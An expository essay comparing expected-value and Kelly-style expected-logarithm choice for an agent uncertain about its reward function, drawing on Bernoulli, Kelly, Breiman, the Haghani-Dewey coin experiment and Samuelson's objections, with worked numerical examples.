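# Should an agent that is uncertain about its objective bet like a Kelly gambler?

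## Two ways to choose when the objective is uncertain

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose when it cannot be sure what its choices will lead to. An agent is anything that acts on beliefs and goals, such as a person, a firm or a robot. In most textbook problems, the agent knows what it wants but is unsure about the world. For example, a walker decides whether to carry an umbrella without knowing if it will rain. In a less familiar kind of problem, the agent is unsure about the goal itself. A trustee may have to act for someone whose will leaves their wishes unclear, and a robot may have to work out what its owner wants from only a handful of demonstrations.

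Machine-learning researchers represent an agent's objective as a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation the agent can bring about, with higher numbers for better situations. In *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) ask how an agent should act when it does not know which reward function is right. They consider this uncertainty normal, because designers write reward functions that only approximate what they want, and many different reward functions fit the same human demonstrations. Each candidate reward function is a reward hypothesis, and the agent's credence in it is the probability the agent assigns to it.

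An agent that is uncertain about its objective can choose between options in two ways. It can average the reward an option brings under each hypothesis, weighting by credence, and pick the option with the highest average. Or it can average the logarithm of reward, much as a gambler does with wealth under the Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets that John Kelly of Bell Labs published in 1956. The two methods often pick the same option. When they differ, the logarithmic method usually favours an option that does tolerably under every hypothesis over one that does very well under one and badly under another.

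### Expected value and expected logarithm

We can define both rules using a lottery that Daniel Bernoulli described in 1738. A ticket costs 9,000 ducats and pays either 20,000 ducats or nothing, with equal probability. The expected value of an uncertain quantity is the sum of its possible values, each multiplied by its probability, so the ticket's expected payout is 10,000 ducats, which is 1,000 more than its price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* recounts that Bernoulli still thought a rich man could sensibly buy the ticket and a pauper could not, because an extra ducat is worth less to someone who already has many.

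A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how good it is, and expected utility is the probability-weighted average of those numbers. If the utility of wealth is its logarithm, expected utility is the expected logarithm of wealth. The geometric mean of wealth gives the same ranking and is easier to read because it is in the same units as wealth. It is the product of the possible values, each raised to the power of its probability. For an even chance of two amounts, that is the square root of their product.

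| Wealth before buying | If the ticket loses | If it wins | Expected wealth | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 21,000 | 11,000 | about 4,583 |
| 100,000 | 91,000 | 111,000 | 101,000 | about 100,504 |

Both people should buy the ticket if the goal is to maximize expected wealth. If the goal is to maximize the expected logarithm of wealth, only the richer one should, because the poorer one would swap a certain 10,000 ducats for a gamble with a geometric mean of less than half that. Under the logarithmic rule, buying is better only for someone whose fortune W exceeds 49,500 ducats, since only then is (W − 9,000)(W + 11,000) greater than W². Someone who owns exactly 9,000 ducats should refuse the ticket however large the prize, because losing would leave them with nothing, and a possible outcome of zero makes the geometric mean zero.

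### Averaging over reward hypotheses

Now let the uncertainty concern the objective. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation, and its return is the total reward it collects over time, with reward t steps ahead usually discounted by a factor γᵗ. Suppose the agent has credence pᵢ in reward hypothesis Rᵢ, and write Vᵢ(π) for the return it expects from policy π if Rᵢ is true. The expected reward of the policy, across all the hypotheses, is then

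Σᵢ pᵢ Vᵢ(π) = Σᵢ pᵢ E[ Σₜ γᵗ Rᵢ(sₜ) ]

= E[ Σₜ γᵗ Σᵢ pᵢ Rᵢ(sₜ) ] = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R̄(sₜ) ]

where sₜ is the situation at step t, E averages over the ways events may unfold under the policy, and R̄ is the credence-weighted average of the reward functions. The only move is to change the order in which the averages are taken. What comes out is the ordinary problem of maximising one known reward function, R̄.

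*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) proved this for problems with finitely many states, where a learner watches an expert, updates its credences over what the expert is pursuing, and then has to act. The proof relies on the fact that a fixed policy spends a fixed (discounted) amount of time in each state, whatever the rewards turn out to be. The policy's value is therefore a weighted sum of the rewards, so its average value across the possible rewards equals its value under the average reward. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to continuous state spaces, assuming bounded rewards and either discounting or a finite horizon so that the total reward stays finite.

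Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 in one reward hypothesis and 0.4 in another. Policy A earns 10 if the first is true and 1 if the second is. Policy B earns 5 either way. An agent that maximises expected reward takes A, because its expected reward is 6.4 and B's is 5. It would make the same choice if it knew for certain that A would earn 6.4 and B would earn 5, so uncertainty about the objective affects its choice only through the average. An agent that maximises the expected logarithm of reward takes B, because the credence-weighted geometric mean is 5 for B and about 3.98 for A.

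The equivalence holds only if the agent's credences are fixed and it has nothing further to learn. If the agent could find out which hypothesis is true before choosing, it would take A or B accordingly, for an expected reward of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8. It should therefore be willing to give up as much as 1.6 units of reward to keep both policies available until it finds out. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) proves that an agent that will learn its true reward function later faces a trade-off between return on the average reward function in the meantime and its expected ability to pursue the true one afterwards. Such an agent will avoid irreversible steps while maximising plain expected reward, so this caution alone is not evidence that an agent needs a logarithm.

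### Three places for the logarithm

"Maximise the expected logarithm" is incomplete unless it specifies what the logarithm applies to. Taking the logarithm of the overall average leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, because a larger number always has a larger logarithm. The logarithm can change a decision only if it goes inside an average, and people have put it in three places.

The Kelly gambler maximises E[log W], the expected logarithm of wealth. Each bet multiplies wealth by some factor, and the logarithm turns the product of those factors into a sum. If the reward in each round is the logarithm of that round's factor, the total reward is the logarithm of the ratio of final to starting wealth. In that sense, a Kelly gambler is an ordinary maximiser of expected reward with an unusual reward function.

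An agent can also apply the logarithm to the return it accumulates, maximising Σᵢ pᵢ E[log Gᵢ], where Gᵢ is the return measured by hypothesis Rᵢ. This makes it averse to risk from chance events even when it is certain of its objective. Given a choice between a sure return of 5 and an even chance of 9 or 2, it takes the 5, because the gamble's geometric mean is about 4.24.

The agent can instead calculate a policy's expected reward under each hypothesis first and then take logarithms, maximising Σᵢ pᵢ log Vᵢ(π). With a known objective it now accepts the same gamble, whose expected return is 5.5. It is cautious only about having the wrong objective. The last two rules coincide when a policy's return is certain under each hypothesis, as with policies A and B, so simple examples like these can easily hide the difference.

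An argument for one of these placements does not automatically support the others. Kelly showed that a gambler who maximises the expected logarithm of wealth achieves the highest long-run growth rate. The proof relies on wealth multiplying from round to round, whereas return in the standard model adds up. It also relies on the frequency of wins settling towards the probability of winning. If one reward hypothesis is true throughout, a credence of 0.6 in a hypothesis does not correspond to such a frequency, because the agent does not have the first objective on six days in ten and the second on the other four. Applying the logarithm across reward hypotheses therefore requires either a different argument or a reason to think the situation resembles repeated betting. One has to settle which quantity is inside the logarithm and what, if anything, is repeated before judging whether a Kelly-style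 rule is right in a given case.

Hedging between objectives does not require a logarithm either. Javed and colleagues, who also work with the expected return under each hypothesis, think that averaging is not cautious enough for fields such as robotics and healthcare. Their method uses no logarithm. It maximises a mixture of the ordinary average and the average over the worst-scoring tail of hypotheses (the "conditional value at risk"). If the tail is the worst 40 per cent of credence, policy A scores 1 there and policy B scores 5, so the agent hedges by choosing B when the ordinary average has less than about 74 per cent of the weight.

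### What the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem requires

The best-known defence of expected value starts from preferences. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern stated conditions on how an agent ranks lotteries, which are options that yield outcomes with given probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the idea with someone who would most like to holiday in Cardiff, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam.

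Completeness requires the agent to prefer one of any two lotteries or be indifferent between them. Transitivity rules out cycles, so an agent that prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam must also prefer Cardiff to Amsterdam. Continuity requires some lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam to be exactly as good as Bangkok for certain, which rules out any outcome so bad that no chance of it, however small, is worth taking. Independence requires that mixing the same third lottery into two others does not change which one the agent prefers. For example, an agent that prefers Cardiff to Bangkok should also prefer an even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam to an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam.

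The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the agent can be represented as maximising the expected value of some utility function. This expected value must be an average weighted by the probabilities, but the utility function can have any shape. It can be linear or logarithmic in money, so someone who maximises expected wealth satisfies the axioms, and so does a Kelly gambler who never risks total ruin. An agent that maximises the expected logarithm of its return also satisfies them, provided the return stays above zero. An agent that instead takes the logarithm of the expected reward under each hypothesis can violate the independence axiom, because it can rank a coin toss between two equally good policies above both of them.

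The theorem also affects how to interpret the numbers in a reward function. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derive utilities from choices between lotteries. If the holidaymaker is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. That figure already reflects the person's attitude to risk, so an agent that took its logarithm would misrepresent their preferences. Many reward functions are not derived this way. If a designer simply assigned points to outcomes, the axioms don't determine whether to average the points or their logarithms.

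The theorem takes probabilities as given, but when the lottery is over objectives, the probabilities are the agent's own credences in reward hypotheses. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem covers that situation by deriving probabilities and utilities together from preferences. However, one of its axioms requires the agent to rank outcomes the same way whichever state of the world is actual. If outcomes are bare physical results, reward hypotheses violate this axiom, because learning which hypothesis is true changes the ranking. One repair is to include the hypothesis in the description of the outcome, as in "a tidy house, when tidiness was the goal".

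The other complication is that the axioms leave the zero point and unit of a utility function open, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. For a single utility function, neither choice affects which option has the highest expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nothing in two people's separate preferences determines whether their units are the same size, and the same problem arises with two reward hypotheses. Suppose the second hypothesis in the earlier case measures reward in units half the size, so that its figures double. Policy A is now worth 10 or 2 and policy B 5 or 10. B now has the higher expected reward, 7 to 6.8, whereas A had it before. The geometric means of both policies grow by the same factor, so B's remains higher. Suppose instead that the second hypothesis uses a lower zero point, which adds 10 to both its original figures. A's expected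 reward is still 1.4 higher than B's, but the geometric means become about 10.39 for A and 7.76 for B, so the agent that maximises the expected logarithm switches from B to A.

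## A favourable coin bet repeated many times

Kelly's case for the logarithm comes from gambling, where the bettor has a known objective, which is to make more money. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time and the bettor can make any bet on it at even money, so a winning dollar returns two dollars and a losing dollar returns nothing. A dollar bet on heads gains 20 cents on average. The bettor can play as many rounds as they like and must decide how much of their money to bet on heads each time.

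### The 20 per cent bet

Suppose the bettor stakes the same fraction f of their current wealth in every round. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f, so the expected logarithm of the factor (using natural logarithms) is

g(f) = 0.6 log(1 + f) + 0.4 log(1 − f)

The slope of this function is 0.6/(1 + f) − 0.4/(1 − f). It is zero when 0.6(1 − f) = 0.4(1 + f), which happens at f = 0.2. The slope is positive below that point and negative above it, so the Kelly bet is 20 per cent of wealth. The same steps give a bet of p − q for any even-money gamble with probability p of winning and a smaller probability q of losing.

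At a stake of 20 per cent of wealth, g is 0.6 × 0.1823 − 0.4 × 0.2231, or about 0.0201. If the bettor wins six rounds in ten, their wealth therefore grows by about 2 per cent a round and doubles roughly every 34 rounds. Mean wealth grows faster, at 4 per cent a round, because the bettor stakes a fifth of their wealth at an average profit of 20 per cent. The table gives results for four fractions, with wealth as a multiple of the starting amount.

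| Share of wealth bet | Growth rate per round | Mean after ten rounds | Median after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | 1.22 | 1.16 |
| 20% | 2.0% | 1.48 | 1.22 |
| 40% | −0.2% | 2.16 | 0.98 |
| 100% | minus infinity | 6.19 | 0 |

The all-in bettor has the highest mean by far, but they go broke unless all ten tosses come up heads, which happens about 0.6 per cent of the time. In that case they hold 1,024 times their stake, and this one outcome accounts for the entire mean of 6.19. The Kelly bettor can't go broke, but they have a 37 per cent chance of getting five heads or fewer, which would leave them with less than they started with.

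The 40 per cent bettor's mean wealth rises by 8 per cent a round, yet their growth rate is slightly negative. After 300 rounds their mean wealth is more than ten billion times what they started with, while their median wealth is about half of what they started with. Ziemba and MacLean (2011), in *Using the Kelly Criterion for Investing*, put the point of zero growth at exactly twice the Kelly bet, which is a close approximation for this coin, where the true figure is about 38.9 per cent. Breiman (1961), in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*, credits Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage with noticing that someone who always bets less than such a critical fraction will, with probability one, see their fortune grow without limit, while someone who always bets more will see it shrink towards nothing.

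### What Kelly proved

Kelly's original problem was about communication. Claude Shannon had defined the rate at which a noisy channel transmits information. A theorem gave this rate a practical meaning by showing that, with a suitable encoding, one can send binary digits at that rate with as few errors as one likes. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) looked for a meaning that would hold even when nothing is encoded. He imagined a gambler who receives the results of baseball games between evenly matched teams over a private wire while bets at even money are still open.

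If the wire is always right, the gambler can bet everything and double their money each time. If it is right only 60 per cent of the time, they are in the same position as the coin bettor. Their best growth rate, with logarithms to base two, is

1 + 0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.029

This is the earlier 2 per cent, expressed in doublings per round. It also equals Shannon's transmission rate for such a wire, in bits per symbol. A wire that is right half the time carries no information and allows no growth.

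Kelly accepted that betting everything maximises expected capital, but pointed out that a gambler who does so and never stops will go broke with probability one. He concluded that, in an endless game, a gambler who maximises the growth rate will "eventually get ahead and stay ahead" of anyone who bets a different fixed fraction. His reason was that the logarithm of wealth adds up from bet to bet and the law of large numbers applies to sums, regardless of how much the gambler enjoys an extra dollar. He also conceded that if the game stops after a set number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler values a fortune compared with being broke. The economist Paul Samuelson later focused his objection on this point.

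Kelly also considers a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He should put the whole dollar on the outcome with the highest expected return, which for our coin is heads. His winnings add up instead of compounding, so the law of large numbers applies to the money itself. He gains 20 cents a week on average and, with probability one, eventually gets ahead of anyone who divides the dollar differently. The long-run argument therefore supports maximising the expected logarithm when gains compound, and expected value when they add up, as an agent's return does in the standard model.

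### Betting in proportion to one's probabilities

Kelly extended the argument to events with many possible outcomes, such as a horse race. Suppose the track takes no cut. A gambler can then spread money over all the horses so as to get the same sum back whichever one wins. Because this has the same effect as holding the money back, nothing is lost by assuming that the gambler bets their entire wealth on every race. Let pₛ be the probability that horse s wins, aₛ the share of wealth the gambler puts on it, and αₛ the amount a winning dollar returns. The expected logarithm of the factor is

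Σₛ pₛ log(aₛαₛ) = Σₛ pₛ log aₛ + Σₛ pₛ log αₛ

The gambler controls only the first sum on the right, which is highest when aₛ = pₛ for every horse. They should therefore divide their money in proportion to their own probabilities and ignore the posted odds.

The coin can be treated as a two-horse race. A gambler who puts 60 per cent of their wealth on heads and 40 per cent on tails ends the round with 1.2 times their wealth after heads and 0.8 times after tails, just as if they had bet 20 per cent on heads and kept the rest. Suppose instead that heads returns three dollars for each dollar bet and tails returns a dollar fifty. The best split is still 60 to 40, but the factors become 1.8 and 0.6, the same as if the gambler had bet 40 per cent on heads and kept the rest. The growth rate rises to about 0.148. The odds affect the growth rate and the amount at risk, but not the best split.

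At even-money odds, the 40 per cent bet on tails loses 20 cents in the dollar on average, so someone maximising expected wealth would never place it. The Kelly bettor places it because it pays out exactly when the bet on heads fails. If the track takes a cut, hedging this way costs money, and the right amount to bet depends on the posted odds again. If a winning dollar on either side returns only $1.90, the Kelly bettor puts about 15.6 per cent on heads, nothing on tails, and holds back the rest.

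### Breiman's theorems

Kelly compared his gambler only with people who bet in fixed proportions, and said that theorems about changing strategies still had to be proved. Breiman proved them five years later for independent repetitions of any favourable game with finitely many outcomes. He allowed a rival gambler to choose each bet based on everything that had happened so far.

Let Sₙ* be the fortune of the bettor who maximises the expected logarithm and Sₙ the rival's fortune after n rounds, with both starting from the same amount. Let g* be the highest expected logarithm available in a round and gₖ the expected logarithm of the rival's bet in round k, given the earlier outcomes. Breiman proved two results about the ratio of their fortunes:

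- With probability one, Sₙ/Sₙ* settles at a finite limit, and the expected value of that limit is at most 1.
- If the rival never makes a bet that could leave them with nothing, then with probability one Sₙ*/Sₙ goes to infinity if and only if the total shortfall Σₖ(g* − gₖ) is infinite.

Ziemba and MacLean call a bettor "essentially different" from the Kelly bettor if their total shortfall in expected logarithm of wealth is infinite. Someone who bets 10 per cent for the first hundred rounds and 20 per cent afterwards is not essentially different, because their shortfall stops growing at about 0.51. Someone who bets 19 per cent forever is essentially different, and the Kelly bettor's fortune will eventually exceed theirs by any given multiple. This may take a long time, because the Kelly bettor gains only about 0.00005 a round in expected logarithm, so the median ratio of the two fortunes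 takes more than 13,000 rounds to reach two.

For fixed fractions, the second result follows from the law of large numbers. The logarithm of the ratio Sₙ*/Sₙ is a sum of n independent terms, each with mean g* − g(f). The sum's mean therefore grows in proportion to n, while its random deviation from that mean typically grows only in proportion to √n. Against a rival who bets 40 per cent, the Kelly bettor is ahead whenever heads make up less than about 65 per cent of the tosses. The probability of this is about 62 per cent after ten tosses, 87 per cent after a hundred and more than 99.9 per cent after a thousand.

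Rivals who change their bets need a further step, which is short for the coin. If the rival bets a fraction f on heads in some round, the expected factor by which Sₙ/Sₙ* changes is

0.6 × (1 + f)/1.2 + 0.4 × (1 − f)/0.8 = 1

This holds for any f, so no betting strategy can make the ratio rise on average. By a standard theorem, a ratio that behaves this way and cannot fall below zero must converge to a finite value. This is consistent with the all-in bettor's much higher mean wealth. After ten rounds, their fortune has a 0.6 per cent chance of being about 165 times the Kelly bettor's, and is otherwise zero. The ratio therefore averages 1, although it is almost certain to end up at zero.

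Breiman's other theorem is about speed. Let T(x) be the number of rounds the rival needs to reach a fortune of x times their stake, and T*(x) the number the log-maximiser needs. As x goes to infinity,

E[T(x)] − E[T*(x)] → (1/g*) Σₖ (g* − E[gₖ])

The right-hand side is never negative. The theorem requires that the possible logarithms of the log-maximiser's factor are not all multiples of a single number, and this coin meets that condition. To understand the formula, one can think of log-wealth as a distance that the Kelly bettor covers at an average speed of g* a round. Each unit of expected logarithm that the rival gives up then delays them by 1/g* rounds. The person who bet 10 per cent for a hundred rounds will reach distant targets about 25 rounds later than the Kelly bettor on average. Someone who keeps betting 10 per cent falls further behind as the target rises, and needs roughly 460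 rounds to multiply their money by a thousand, while the Kelly bettor needs roughly 350.

The Kelly bettor may reach nearby targets later than a rival, but Breiman showed that the average delay is always less than some fixed number of rounds. He also looked at bettors who want the best chance of reaching a target within a set number of coin tosses. Their best strategy is different from Kelly's. For example, if they have one toss left and need to double their money, they should stake everything. But as the number of tosses grows, the Kelly bettor's chance of success approaches the best achievable chance, whatever the target.

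These results concern the long run, but the Kelly bet also has some support over shorter periods if the aim is to maximise median wealth. Ethier (2004) argued that maximising the median fortune is a desirable property of the Kelly system. *Exact Finite-Horizon Quantile Kelly for Repeated Multi-Outcome Events* (Long, 2026) gives an exact rule for a fixed number of rounds. The gambler maximises the median by making the Kelly bet for a coin whose probability of heads equals the median share of wins. In ten tosses of the 60/40 coin, the median number of heads is six, so the best bet is the usual Kelly bet of 20 per cent of wealth. In three tosses the median is two, so the best bet is a third of wealth, which gives a median of 1.185 times starting wealth, compared with 1.152 for betting 20 per cent.

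### What the growth theorem assumes

According to Kelly, the gambler must be able to reinvest profits and vary the amount they bet. The allowance example shows what happens when they can't reinvest. Someone who faces an all-or-nothing choice can't vary their bet. If each round of the coin game required a stake of at least half the player's wealth, any player who kept betting would be above the critical fraction and headed for ruin, even though every bet had a positive expected value. Not playing would give the best growth rate. Breiman also assumes that money is infinitely divisible, so that a bettor on a losing streak can keep making smaller bets.

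The theorem also needs many rounds, each with a fresh draw. If a coin's first toss settled all the others, it might come up heads every time with a probability of 0.6 and tails every time with a probability of 0.4. Someone who bet 20 per cent of their wealth on heads each round would then either gain 20 per cent every round or lose 20 per cent every round. Playing longer would never bring their growth rate towards 2 per cent, because there is only one draw. An agent with a credence of 0.6 in one reward hypothesis is in much the same position.

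Finally, the bettor has to know the probabilities. Someone who thinks the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time will calculate a Kelly bet of 40 per cent. If the true probability is 60 per cent, their growth rate will be slightly below zero.

### People betting on the coin

Haghani and Dewey (2016), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, let 61 people play this game for real money. Most were students of economics and finance or young professionals at finance firms. Each had $25 and thirty minutes to bet on a simulated coin, enough time for a quick player to make about 300 flips. The instructions stated in bold that the coin had a 60 per cent chance of heads. Players could bet any amount they had, to the nearest cent, on either side, and would take home their final balance up to a maximum. They knew there was a maximum, but the experimenters told them the amount ($250) only when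 they placed a bet that could reach it.

Only 21 per cent of the players reached the cap, which Haghani and Dewey count as finishing with at least $200, and 28 per cent went bust, finishing with less than $2. The rest ended with $75 on average, and the average payout across all players was $91. In their simulations, a player who bet a constant 10, 15 or 20 per cent of their balance on heads on every flip would have reached the cap about 95 per cent of the time, with an expected payout of just under $240.

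Some of the losses came from betting too much. Eighteen players staked everything on a single flip, which gave them a 40 per cent chance of immediate ruin if they chose heads and 60 per cent if they chose tails. Some raised their bets after losing. But the average bet was only 15 per cent of the balance, below the Kelly bet, and the simulations suggest that betting a steady 40 per cent would have reached the cap about 70 per cent of the time, and that a steady 5 per cent would have done about as well. Constant overbetting would therefore have served the players much better than switching erratically between very small and very large bets, as they did. Two thirds of them also bet on tails at some point, and those who did so most often were more likely to do it just after a run of heads.

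The bankruptcies do not show how someone maximising expected value would fare. Such a player would never bet on tails at these odds. If they knew about the cap, they would not stake everything at the start either, because a balance of $25 can only grow tenfold and going broke forfeits all later flips. *The Kelly Coin-Flipping Game* calculates the exact bets that maximise expected payout by working backwards from the last flip. With a balance of $25, this player stakes everything if three or fewer flips remain, but only about $3 if 150 remain, which is less than the Kelly bet of $5. Over 300 flips they average $246.61, compared with about $236 for someone who bets 20 per cent until they reach the cap. The gap is wider in shorter games, such as one of 23 flips, where the averages are about $94 and $59.

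Without the cap, the expected-value player would bet everything on every flip and almost certainly lose it all. Starting with $25, the Kelly bettor would have a median of $10,504 after 300 flips, according to Haghani and Dewey, and a mean of about $3.2 million. The players in the experiment didn't know how high the cap was, so a player who expected it to be very high had some reason to bet more than the amount in the exact solution.

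The players also had money outside the game. Viswanathan (2016), in *Generalizing the Kelly Strategy*, shows that this can make it rational to bet more than the Kelly fraction of the game balance, even all of it. Someone with $1,000 in the bank and $25 in the game who wants to maximise the expected logarithm of their total wealth would ideally bet 20 per cent of $1,025, or $205, on a single flip. They have only $25 to bet, so they should bet all of it. Whether a bet is too large under the Kelly criterion therefore depends on how much of the player's wealth is counted, and Haghani and Dewey doubted that their players thought of $25 as all the money they had.

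## Samuelson's bettor and the limits of the long run

Anyone who keeps betting differently from the Kelly bettor will almost certainly fall behind in the end. Paul Samuelson accepted this but argued for decades that it is no reason to bet like Kelly. He thought bettors should care about the expected utility of the money they end up with. Someone can finish ahead of a rival almost every time and still have lower expected utility, because the rival's advantage in the few runs they win may outweigh their shortfall in all the others.

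### A bet over lunch

The argument starts with a bet that Samuelson offered some colleagues at lunch, described in his *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963). They could call a coin toss, winning $200 if right and losing $100 if wrong. One colleague refused, saying he would feel the loss more than the gain, but offered to take a hundred such bets in a row because he thought the law of averages would make him virtually sure to come out ahead. He was right about the odds, since he needed only 34 correct calls out of 100, and the probability of getting at least that many is above 99.9 per cent. His average gain would have been $5,000.

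He could also have lost as much as $10,000. Samuelson proved that someone who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth they might reach should also refuse a series of 100. Whatever happens in the first 99 tosses, the hundredth is a single bet they would refuse, so 100 tosses are worse for them than 99. By the same reasoning, 99 are worse than 98, and so on down to none.

The condition about every level of wealth matters. Samuelson warned in a footnote that a long sequence might be worth taking if the single bet became acceptable at higher levels of wealth and losses at lower levels were not infinitely bad. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, found that even people who become more willing to take a given bet as they get richer need more wealth to accept a longer sequence of bets. For example, someone whose utility is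 −1/w, where w is wealth, needs $401 to take the lunch bet once and $1,103 to take it eleven times.

Samuelson thought his colleague should have asked for a hundred bets of $2 against $1. Over a small enough range any smooth utility function is close to a straight line, so anyone who maximises expected utility will take a favourable bet if it is small enough. The hundred small bets divide the original risk into pieces instead of adding new risks to it, as a hundred full-sized bets would.

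The colleague was in effect choosing whichever option was more likely to leave him better off. Samuelson showed that this rule can produce a cycle. Suppose option X has a 51 per cent chance of gaining $1 and a 49 per cent chance of losing $100. Option Y is to do nothing. Option Z has a 51 per cent chance of losing $1 and a 49 per cent chance of gaining $100. Under the rule, X beats Y and Y beats Z. But Z beats X, because Z does better unless X gains $1 and Z loses $1, which happens 26 per cent of the time. The rule doesn't reliably lead to the Kelly bet either. In one toss of the 60/40 coin, a larger bet on heads beats a smaller one 60 per cent of the time, so following the rule means betting everything.

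### Four bettors and one coin

Samuelson criticised the Kelly criterion in 1971, in *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing or Gambling*. He agreed that a Kelly bettor, who maximises the geometric mean, is "virtually certain" to end a long sequence with more wealth than a bettor who doesn't. But he showed that if someone's utility from wealth w is wᵞ/γ, for some number γ other than zero, the Kelly strategy is not the best one for them however many rounds they play. Nor does it become a good approximation to the best one as the number of rounds grows.

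He later made the point with three imaginary investors, in letters that Ziemba (2016) discusses in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*. Tom's utility is √w, Dick's is log w and Harriet's is −1/w. As they grow richer, extra dollars lose their value most slowly for Tom and fastest for Harriet. Ziemba added a fourth investor, Victor, whose utility is w.

On the 60/40 coin, the best fraction f for someone with utility wᵞ/γ satisfies

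0.6(1 + f)ᵞ⁻¹ = 0.4(1 − f)ᵞ⁻¹, so (1 + f)/(1 − f) = 1.5^(1/(1 − γ))

For Tom, γ is 1/2, the right-hand side is 2.25, and the best bet is about 38.5 per cent of wealth. For Harriet, γ is −1, the right-hand side is √1.5, and the best bet is about 10.1 per cent. As γ approaches zero, the best bet approaches Dick's 20 per cent. Victor gains from every increase in the bet, so he stakes everything.

The table shows the guaranteed amount, as a multiple of starting wealth, that each person would consider as good as playing 100 rounds at each stake.

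| Bettor and utility | Bets 10.1% | Bets 20% | Bets 38.5% | Bets 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harriet, −1/w | 2.76 | 1.00 | 0.0003 | 0 |
| Dick, log w | 4.55 | 7.49 | 1.11 | 0 |
| Tom, √w | 5.81 | 19.8 | 50.5 | almost 0 |
| Victor, w | 7.39 | 50.5 | 1,654 | 83 million |

If Tom and Dick each make their preferred bet, Dick will be ahead about 82 per cent of the time after 100 rounds and about 99.9 per cent of the time after 1,000. Tom should still not copy him, because Tom values the larger winnings his own bet brings in a lucky run. With 60 heads in 100 tosses, Tom has 1.11 times his starting wealth and Dick has 7.49 times, but with 70 heads Tom has about 3,700 times and Dick about 430. For Tom, betting Dick's way for 100 rounds would be as bad as losing 61 per cent of his money at the start and then betting his own way. The equivalent loss over ten rounds is only 9 per cent, so copying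 Dick becomes worse for Tom as the game gets longer.

Harriet values the Kelly bet on this coin exactly as much as not playing, because the bet doesn't change the expected value of 1/w: 0.6/1.2 + 0.4/0.8 = 1. This is true for any number of rounds. Dick has about a 3 per cent chance of getting 50 heads or fewer in 100 tosses, which would leave him with at most 13 per cent of his money. For Harriet, outcomes like these cancel all the benefit of growth in the others.

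### Why the number of rounds drops out

Suppose one round is left and the bettor has wealth w. A bet of fraction f multiplies this by a random factor X, so expected utility is

E[(wX)ᵞ/γ] = (wᵞ/γ) E[Xᵞ]

The bettor's wealth appears only in the factor outside the average, so the best f is the same at every level of wealth. Let c be the value of E[Xᵞ] at that f. Having w with one round to go is then worth c × wᵞ/γ. With two rounds to go, the bettor maximises the expected value of this new function, which is the old utility function multiplied by a positive constant. The same f is therefore best again, and the argument repeats for any number of rounds. With logarithmic utility, each round adds a constant to the function instead of multiplying it by a constant, which also leaves the best f unchanged.

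The proof compares the fixed fraction with every other strategy, including those that respond to wins and losses. It assumes that the rounds are independent, that the odds stay the same, and that the bettor's entire wealth is in the game until the end. Economists call such utility functions myopic because a bettor who has one can treat every round as if it were the last.

Other utility functions are not myopic, so future bets can change the value of present money. To someone who needs $5 for a bus and has no other use for money, $2.50 is worthless unless a double-or-nothing bet is on offer, in which case it is worth half a bus ride. But a long series of future bets does not push everyone's valuation towards the logarithm, which would have justified Kelly's rule for almost anybody facing a long game. The value Tom, Harriet and Victor put on money keeps its shape however many bets lie ahead.

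Samuelson applied the result to retirement saving in *The backward art of investing money*, a column he wrote for Institutional Investor in his late eighties. If market returns are independent from year to year, he and his more cautious wife should each hold the same share in stocks at 60 as at 30. He acknowledged that a young professional may have other reasons to hold more, such as future wages or the option of working harder after a loss.

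By then he had also written *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big* (1979) in words of one syllable. MathInvestor's *Two tales of the Kelly formula* (2013) suggests he did this so that even his opponents could understand it. Samuelson's paper opens by conceding that the log bettor will, with a probability approaching one, "beat me who acts to meet my own tastes for risk".

### What Kelly's defenders reply

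Ziemba, who has used Kelly-style betting on horse races and futures, concedes most of Samuelson's points. He agrees that the Kelly strategy maximises expected utility only for people with logarithmic utility, and that it can lose badly over any finite period. In his own simulation, a Kelly bettor starting with 1,000 made 700 bets, each with an average profit of 14 per cent of the stake. Over 1,000 repetitions, the bettor finished ahead in 87 per cent of runs and multiplied their money more than a hundredfold in 16.6 per cent, but ended the worst run with 18.

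Thorp (2006), in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack, Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, presents Kelly's rule as an attractive course between betting everything, as Victor does, and making the smallest bet allowed, which minimises both the chance of ruin and the gain. The near-certainty of ruin from betting everything is a good reason to doubt that many people are like Victor. But Tom and Harriet also bet between these extremes, and the long-run merits Thorp lists for Kelly's rule give neither of them a reason to switch to it.

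Ziemba and MacLean go further and call the logarithm the riskiest utility function anyone should consider. They point out that someone who bets more than the Kelly fraction has a lower growth rate and is less likely to double their money before losing half of it. Tom could answer that he isn't trying to maximise either of those things. Ziemba also says that Tom will eventually go bankrupt, which is too strong. In Ziemba's example, a stock that either quadruples or falls to a quarter of its value, Tom's growth rate is exactly zero, and by a theorem that Thorp states, his fortune will swing between enormous and tiny values forever. On the 60/40 coin, Tom's growth rate is about 0.1 per cent a round, so his fortune grows very slowly but without limit.

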